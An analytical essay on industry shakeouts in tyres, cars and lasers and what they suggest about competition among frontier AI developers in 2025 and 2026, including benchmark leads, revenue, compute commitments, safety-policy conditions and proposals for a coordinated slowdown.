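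Some firms counted as exits did not fail. The data behind the table record an exit whenever a firm stops making the product, even if it does well in another business. Competitors also buy many of the firms that disappear in a shakeout.

### One big invention or many small ones

Jovanovic and MacDonald, in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), attribute a shakeout to a single major invention that makes large-scale production much cheaper. Firms that fail to adopt it have to leave the industry. For American tyres, which had a big shakeout in the 1920s, they identify the invention as the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine from 1916. Car sales did not appear to explain the shakeout, and none of the industry's other major inventions seems to have raised the best size for a firm enough to cause another shakeout.

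Klepper's 1996 explanation doesn't require such an invention. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make its product saves money on every unit, so the same discovery is worth more to a larger firm. Large firms therefore do more research, which lowers their costs and helps them grow further. Early entrants have had more time to grow, so they gain the most. Eventually newcomers can't enter at a profit, and smaller firms have to leave.

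Evidence from Klepper and Simons' four industries supports this second explanation. Single inventions rarely stood out from the steady run of improvements, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one invention caused each shakeout. The success of early entrants and the leaders' share of innovation both fit Klepper's account. But his theory emphasised improvements in production, and their timing varied between industries. They increased for many years around the shakeouts in cars and tyres, but in televisions and penicillin they were greatest at the start and then declined. Klepper and Simons concluded that large firms' advantage in research applied to new products as well as production methods.

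The four industries also fit poorly with a third explanation, in which customers settle on a dominant design and firms turn from improving the product to making it more cheaply. Product innovation slowed around the start of the shakeouts in cars and tyres, but in televisions and penicillin it increased after the shakeouts began.

If Klepper is right, a shakeout requires neither secrecy nor a large gap in capability. Suppose a tyre costs $10 to make, and each year a firm can spend $500,000 on research to cut that cost by another 50 cents. Everyone can copy the improvement for free a year later. In the first year, the price settles at $9.75:

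| Firm's yearly output | Profit with research | Profit without research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tyres | $750,000 | −$1.25 million |
| 200,000 tyres | −$450,000 | −$50,000 |

The small firm loses less money without research, but it never makes a profit. A year later it can make tyres for $9.50, but by then the price has fallen to $9.25. It is never more than a year behind the leader, and its costs are only about 5% higher. A firm needs to sell 2 million tyres a year to break even. The small cost gap is enough to drive the firm out because the leader keeps cutting its own costs and customers buy on price.

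### Changes that build on old skills and changes that destroy them

A new technology may also affect established firms and newcomers differently. In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments*, Tushman and Anderson (1986) followed American minicomputer makers, cement producers and airlines from each industry's beginning to 1980. They found long periods of small improvements interrupted by breakthroughs that either built on established firms' existing skills or made those skills obsolete.

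New firms introduced most of the breakthroughs that made old skills obsolete, and the number of firms entering the industry then rose relative to the number leaving. Established firms introduced most of the breakthroughs that built on existing skills, after which entry fell relative to exit. Both effects weakened with successive breakthroughs in an industry. In both cases, the firms that introduced a breakthrough grew faster than the others.

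A rapid change can therefore ruin the leading firms and still leave an industry with as many firms as before, or more. In AI, a training method that works best with a very large number of chips would build on the strengths of the largest developers. A method that needed few chips would make those strengths less valuable and let new firms enter. Tushman and Anderson studied only three industries, but their distinction is a good reason not to predict the number of survivors from the pace of change alone.

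### Why laser makers survived for so long

The number of American laser producers rose between 1961 and 1994, while the industry improved quickly. *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (Klepper and Thompson, 2003) traces 464 firms that entered the industry in that period. Klepper's slides describe lasers as the "exception that proves the rule".

Lasers differ in wavelength, power and other properties, so a laser that cuts metal is no use for eye surgery or scanning. Each use was a separate niche, and new uses, such as CD players, created room for new firms. Of the 464 firms, 55% only ever made one of nine broad types of laser. Niches also disappeared, for example when a newer crystal replaced ruby in many applications. A firm making only one type of laser had a 15% chance of leaving the industry in a given year, compared with 8% for a firm making three types. None of the few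 firms making six or more types left the industry in any year.

Around 1988, engineers found a practical way to power crystal lasers with small semiconductor lasers instead of lamps. *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, 2014) reports that this made crystal lasers cheaper and let them produce many more wavelengths. Crystal lasers began to compete in niches that only other types of laser had served. The number of American laser producers peaked at 172 in 1996 and fell to 87 by 2007, although worldwide sales grew about 20% a year.

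The shakeout supports parts of both main explanations. A single advance set it off, as Jovanovic and MacDonald would expect, but adopting the advance did not by itself protect a firm. Firms that adopted it were less likely to leave a niche only if they made many kinds of laser, which Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper take as a sign of size. Early entrants had no clear survival advantage before 1988 but did better than later entrants afterwards. Being early therefore seems to have mattered only once the niches merged and a firm could use one improvement across a much larger market.

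Klepper and Thompson suspect that something similar happened in cars and tyres. At first, firms specialised in different varieties, and perhaps in different regions. Major product innovations then slowed, so fewer new niches appeared, and producers expanded across the country, each offering many varieties. But they acknowledge that their own model of niches can't explain the shakeouts in these industries.

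German laser makers had access to the same science but did not go through a shakeout. Buenstorf and Heinisch found that the number of firms stopped growing in the late 1990s and stayed roughly level through 2013. Individual firms still failed, moved into other markets or sold themselves, and Lambda Physik, an early German leader, became part of the American company Coherent. But new firms took their place. University scientists founded some of them, and these startups became more competitive after Germany changed its rules on academic patents and began to support university founders. Buenstorf and Heinisch think this helps explain why the number of firms held up.

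### When followers stop trying

A follower may also cut back on research long before it leaves the market. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied patents by British companies between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to those cited more often. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower where competition was very weak or very strong.

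They explain the shape by the different incentives of firms that are level with their rivals and firms that are behind. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it is ahead of its rival and nothing if it is behind. If competition is weak, two level firms can keep prices up and earn 40 each, so getting ahead is worth an extra 60 and catching up is worth 40. If competition is fierce, level firms earn only 5 each, so getting ahead is worth 95 but catching up only 5.

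Fiercer competition therefore makes level rivals innovate more and followers innovate less. It also means that one firm is ahead more of the time, because level firms try harder to get ahead and followers have less reason to catch up. Aghion and his co-authors found evidence for both predictions. The gap between firms tended to be larger where competition was stronger, and the upside-down U was steeper in industries whose firms were closer together.

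Strong competition could thus weaken itself. If several AI developers sell nearly identical models at cost, investors have little reason to finance a follower that can expect only to catch up. But the theory assumes that a follower never falls more than one step behind, because it gets the leader's previous technology for free each time the leader advances. The theory therefore doesn't cover a gap that keeps growing, and the British data measure how much firms innovated, not whether they survived.

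### If change were much faster

In Klepper's explanation, faster change raises the minimum size of a firm unless research also gets cheaper. Suppose the tyre makers found an improvement every month instead of every year, each still cost $500,000, and rivals copied it after a month. A firm would have only a month's sales to recover the cost, so it would need to sell 24 million tyres a year instead of 2 million. If each improvement cost a twelfth as much, the minimum would stay at 2 million. Whether small firms survive automated research would therefore depend on whether the cost of an advance falls as fast as the time it takes.

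Klepper and Thompson's model of niches gives a different answer. In the long run, the average number of firms is

firms = *C* × (1 − e⁻ᵐ)

where *C* is the number of potential entrants and *m* is the average number of niches that each of them serves. Suppose there are 500 potential entrants, each enters 2% of new niches, two new niches appear every year and each lasts ten years. There are then about 20 niches at any time, *m* is 0.4, and the industry has about 165 firms. If niches appear ten times as often and last a tenth as long, there are still 20 niches and 165 firms, but a typical firm lasts a tenth as long as before. If niches last only a tenth as long but appear just twice as often, the number of firms falls to about 38. In this model, the number of survivors depends on whether new niches appear as fast as old ones close.

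If a product's price fell by two-thirds every year, matching the estimated pace at which AI algorithms have become more efficient, Jovanovic and Tse's curve would put the start of a shakeout about three to five years after the product went on sale. This estimate is rough because the curve is based on only eight products, all manufactured goods, and even the price of penicillin, which fell the fastest, fell more slowly than that.

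The products of these industries did little of the research that improved them. A better tyre does not help design the next one, and Klepper's large firms pulled ahead by selling more, not because their products made their researchers more productive. The industries are good evidence that steady progress and quick copying can still leave only a few firms, but they aren't evidence of how many would survive self-sustaining acceleration. Their shakeouts also lasted for years, which gave owners time to sell a failing business and founders time to start another. The university scientists who helped keep up the number of German laser makers had often spent years training in the field, and a much faster shakeout could be over before people like them had started their firms.

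## Competition among AI developers in 2025 and 2026

AI models now do part of the research that produces better models, so AI developers test the argument about fast progress more closely than any earlier industry did. The test is still incomplete because people lead about three-quarters of Anthropic's work on models, by the company's own measure.

### How many developers there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the best model a company has to be. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, at 161.3. This table counts the companies whose best model came within a given distance of it, and converts the distance into time at the recent pace of 14 points a year:

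| Distance from the top score | Time at the recent pace | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | under a month | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| 7 points | 6 months | also Google and Meta | 4 |
| 10 points | about 9 months | also Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot | 7 |
| 13 points | about 11 months | also DeepSeek and xAI | 9 |

Any answer from two to nine is therefore defensible. Epoch's uncertainty range for a typical model also spans about ten points, so several of these companies could be ranked in the wrong order.

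The count also depends on the country. According to Epoch AI, American companies made every model that has topped the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

By October, Google had almost caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. The three-point gap is less than three months of progress at the recent pace.

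The competition looks closer when ordinary users judge the models. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings for mid-October, lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points. Four Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai, were within 50 points of it. Z.ai's model trailed by 47 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that users would prefer Gemini only about 57% of the time. But these votes measure what people like, and someone asking for a holiday itinerary may not notice a difference that would matter greatly in AI research.

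All nine companies in the table were still developing AI that autumn, although xAI now belongs to SpaceX. This isn't yet strong evidence against a shakeout. The number of American carmakers took 16 years to fall by 60%, and the AI industry has had only a few years of large sales.

### Who held first place

GPT-4 had the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change, however small, so some of these changes may be measurement error.

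Many of the changes in first place were also between models from the same company. According to the scores in Epoch AI's tables, about a dozen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, but first place passed from one company to another only four times. Google took it from OpenAI in March 2025 and again that November, and OpenAI took it back a little over three weeks later each time. OpenAI held first place for all but about six weeks of those 21 months.

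The lead lasted longer than the seven-week median suggests, but it was often very small. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that scored 0.3 points apart. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the model was also 0.3 points behind the leader. OpenAI led for nearly two years, but its lead was never large enough to test whether a large gap drives rivals out.

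GPT-4's year in first place is a better test of that claim. It was the longest any model had held that position on record, yet Anthropic and Google caught up with OpenAI. This case shows that a year can be too short to eliminate well-funded rivals, at least when the leading company's model does little to speed up the company's research.

Which model ranks first also depends on the tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models soon after Astra's release in September 2026. Epoch then gave Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's model, 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A model's score can also change, and Epoch had raised Astra's to 169 by late October.

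On a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the three largest American developers changed places in the autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first at the end of October, according to Linford's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (2026). Artificial Analysis had just made 60% of its tests private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also passed Carbon. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Carbon 60 points, and its figures imply about 62 for Astra.

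### Revenue and the cost of computing

Anthropic grew very quickly without a clear advantage on these indexes. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). From January to June, OpenAI's models had the highest scores on Epoch's index. Anthropic's strength in software engineering may partly explain why it grew so quickly without leading the index, because a company that buys AI to write programs has little reason to pay for better mathematics.

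A sales figure for OpenAI is harder to find. In September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, so the two companies may be about the same size. Neither figure is a full year's audited revenue, since companies' quarterly results are normally unaudited and annual recurring revenue is extrapolated from current business. Google and Meta sell AI alongside search and advertising, so it is difficult to say what share of the whole market OpenAI and Anthropic have.

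AI developers' computing costs push the industry strongly toward concentration. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. At the third-quarter pace, the total equals about 13 years of revenue, and the $69.8 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than one year's. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can pay for now, but the plan depends on continued growth. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

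Some of this computing power will serve customers and bring in revenue directly. A developer has to pay for the rest whatever its sales, and that cost limits how many companies the market can support. If research costs grow faster than sales, even a rapidly growing market can end up supporting fewer companies. Suppose research and training at the frontier cost $40 billion a year, and a developer keeps half its revenue after paying to run its models for customers. It needs $80 billion in sales to break even, so a market of $240 billion can support three such companies. If the cost of research and training then doubles while the market grows by half, there is room for only two.

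Investors have so far been willing to fund more than one AI developer. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), although American share indexes were at seven-month lows. With this much money, a developer can compete for years without making a profit. But if investors lose confidence, they can withdraw support from several developers at once, and a company with large commitments and little cash could then fail even if its models were good.

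### Falling prices and new entrants

Prices have fallen. Developers usually charge per million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, 20% less than the previous version. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also 20% cheaper than its predecessor. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output.

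Older levels of capability have become cheaper much faster. GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller of OpenAI's two November models, matched the company's original GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task, eleven weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Epoch AI attributes the general fall in prices to both better technology and competition.

Epoch also found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a developer would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. But if a leader improves as fast as others copy it, customers who want the best model will keep paying for it, much as the large tyre maker in the earlier example stayed ahead of a small one that was only a year behind.

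New companies can enter the market more easily with models below the frontier. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, sells a model for $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, and Arena's users rate it nearly as highly as the leading models. In November, Baidu and the American startup Thinking Machines Lab both released lower-cost models, and Baidu published its model's parameters. Meta sells Muse Ember for $0.10 per million input tokens, an eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2. PYMNTS describes Muse Ember as built for repetitive work while a larger model does the planning. A customer can use both models for the same job, so the cheaper model can survive without outperforming the larger one.

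The economist DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that the industry is no longer winner-take-all if Epoch's index is the right measure and the best model's advantage over the others has really fallen from 26% to 6%. He expects models to become a commodity and the money to go to whoever adapts them to customers' own work. But percentages of an index score can be misleading, since GPT-5's score of 150 was set by convention. If the 6% refers to the scores themselves, it comes to nearly ten points at the current level, or about eight months of progress, and some customers would pay a lot to avoid being that far behind.

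Similar capabilities also do not guarantee similar economic results. Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like those behind DeepSeek-R1 can close a gap in capability but may not close the gap in how widely each side uses AI, and certainly don't close the gap in data centres. A richer developer could still build more computing capacity and pull ahead later. Among his simulations without self-reinforcing technology, those that reached a hundredfold income gap took a median of about 14.5 years. Two years of close competition between models are therefore weak evidence against this slower route to concentration.

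### Shared owners and cut-off access

The main companies are not fully independent of one another. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, or at least 9% of its outstanding shares. Google's parent, Alphabet, also joined AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC in a private sale alongside the listing, in which they together bought another $26 billion of shares. Because Google owns part of Anthropic, its competitor, it has slightly less incentive to drive it out of the market.

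A stronger rival can't eliminate Anthropic by buying control of it on the stock market, because its seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic may still fail or agree to a merger.

Companies that build products on other developers' models are more exposed. Cursor makes a coding program that uses AI models from several companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the date. The purchase gave Cursor a rich owner with its own models, but also made it part of an OpenAI competitor.

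Such a decision does more harm when the gap between suppliers' models is larger. If another developer sells a model that is nearly as good, Cursor's customers may hardly notice the loss. If OpenAI's model were a year ahead, Cursor would have to offer worse coding help or lose its most demanding customers. A capability gap can therefore harm companies that never tried to build frontier models.

Nvidia, which sells chips to many AI developers, is buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. It has promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise, because more developers sharing models means more customers for its chips. But every open developer that relies on the site will depend on Nvidia for distribution,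 and often for hardware too.

SpaceX may also illustrate how a lagging company can do well without continuing to compete in frontier models. In November, the AI commentator Zvi suggested in *AI #196* that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute." If it did, it would be like the follower that earns more by renting out its chips than by using them itself, and there would be one fewer frontier developer.

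### Policies that depend on a lead

Developers' beliefs about who is ahead affect what they promise about safety. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

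Such a condition limits how long a pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead of its closest competitor and considers a three-month lead significant. If Anthropic pauses and the competitor continues at the same pace, after two months the lead falls below three months and the condition no longer holds. The two companies were level on Epoch's index in October, so the condition wouldn't have required a pause then.

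The reason for this condition is that if one developer stops alone, another may soon build the same dangerous model, perhaps with less care. But the condition makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when models of such races tend to predict the greatest temptation to cut precautions. If every developer adopted the same condition and none was far ahead, none would have to stop.

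Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader promise on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its AI systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This promise makes no exception for a competitor that is close behind. But it is much less specific than a policy that states when a company has to stop, and a promise to new shareholders is easy to make before the company has to give anything up to keep it.

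### The proposals to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed slowing the rate at which the best models improve. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research. According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day.

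Martin, a former American official who worked on the security risks of foreign investment, compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. He adds that investors discourage slowing down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell after the calls for restraint. A slowdown would also affect the wider economy, since one forecast puts AI capital spending at as much as 2.5% of American economic output in 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay its listing. Anthropic listed about ten weeks after Amodei's essay.

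For a joint slowdown to work, competitors must be able to check one another's pace. In November, OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity had changed over time, and proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It is measured after a model's first and longest stage of training and is useful for tracking that stage, but a developer could still improve the model a lot through later training or better tools. Outsiders would also need a reason to trust the reported numbers. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to admit some outside evaluators to the company.

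The proposals have had no obvious effect on releases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within a ten-day period in November. They may have done much of the training before the September discussion, so these launches can't show whether research has slowed since.

Companies outside the agreement could also gain on those inside it. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models is about 8 points. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, the gap would close in about 14 months, within the one to two years that Amodei wants to gain. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a follower that learns mainly by copying would also slow down once there was less to copy. Even so, an agreement among American companies might not last long unless Chinese developers joined or also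 slowed.

A further objection is that the companies would be forming a cartel. Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money on research and keep their prices up. If they also decide what counts as safe, they can set conditions that they already meet and a newcomer can't afford to meet. Customers would wait longer for better medicines and software, and would have to trust the companies' claim that the delay was for the customers' benefit. Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement even if everyone involved wants to prevent a disaster.

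One reply is that an agreement could cover only the training of the most capable models and leave companies free to compete on price and service. A normal cartel also benefits its members at everyone else's expense, while a slowdown might protect people outside the race who would suffer from an accident. This reply is much stronger if a government sets the limits and an independent body checks them, because the companies then don't decide for themselves how much to compete. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out what he thinks legislation should include.

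Even a law can protect established companies, for example if it requires evaluations that a startup can't afford. Applying the law only to models above a high level of capability or computing power could avoid some of this. Prices offer a rough check on whether companies are colluding. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just cut their prices by a fifth, which a working cartel would have little reason to do, although their identical prices might look suspicious by themselves.

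### Scoring the 2008 predictions

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about much more than the number of survivors. Several of their positions, from the 2008 debate and later additions to their book, are now easier to judge:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI or emulated human brains come first? | Emulations slightly more likely | AI more likely | AI does paid work, and emulations remain distant |
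| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising basis for AI? | Yes | Almost no chance | The leading models learn from text and don't need it |
| Will AI developers settle on similar designs? | Yes | Expected designs to differ too much for easy sharing | Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer |
| Does AI need enormous computing power? | Hardware and accumulated knowledge matter most | A desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a human-level mind | Frontier models need vast data centres |

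Yudkowsky did better on the first two and Hanson on the last two, which matter more for competition. Similar designs help ideas spread between companies. Frontier developers also need so much computing power that "a brain in a box in a basement" seems the wrong description of them. Someone may yet find a far more efficient design, so Yudkowsky could still be right about what is possible. But people who relied on his view in 2008 would have been surprised by how much later progress came from larger computers.

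Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs built to the same design would form their own concepts and could not easily exchange them. Researchers can now combine related models by averaging their parameters, and can connect a language model to one trained on images, so Hanson was right that sharing would become easier. But averaging usually requires models that began their training together, and developers still spend huge sums training new models instead of adding to a shared one. Yudkowsky's picture of separate projects that each do their own learning therefore still describes the largest companies fairly well.

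Yudkowsky and Hanson can each also claim the transformer as evidence for his view of how progress happens. It was a simple idea with a very large effect, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Developers then needed many smaller improvements, more data and much larger computers to turn it into today's models, which is closer to Hanson's view.

The record so far supports Hanson's side of the main dispute, which was whether one project would leave the others behind. Several developers have stayed within months of one another, and when one gained an advantage, the rest soon matched it. The leading companies also do almost the opposite of the UberTool plan. They sell their best tools to millions of people, including programmers at rival companies, and use the revenue to build the next ones. There are exceptions, such as the security models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer only to approved customers,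 but the companies restrict these mainly to prevent misuse.

Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that these years don't test his prediction. He expected one project to pull ahead suddenly once AI could improve itself well enough for each improvement to lead quickly to another, and people still direct the work at every known developer. Close competition before that point is compatible with his prediction. But by the same reasoning, his defenders can't count the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 as confirmation. Hanson's side can't claim confirmation either, because he based his forecast on economies in which people did nearly all the inventing. A few years of competition between companies that still rely on human researchers can't show that the same pattern will hold without them.
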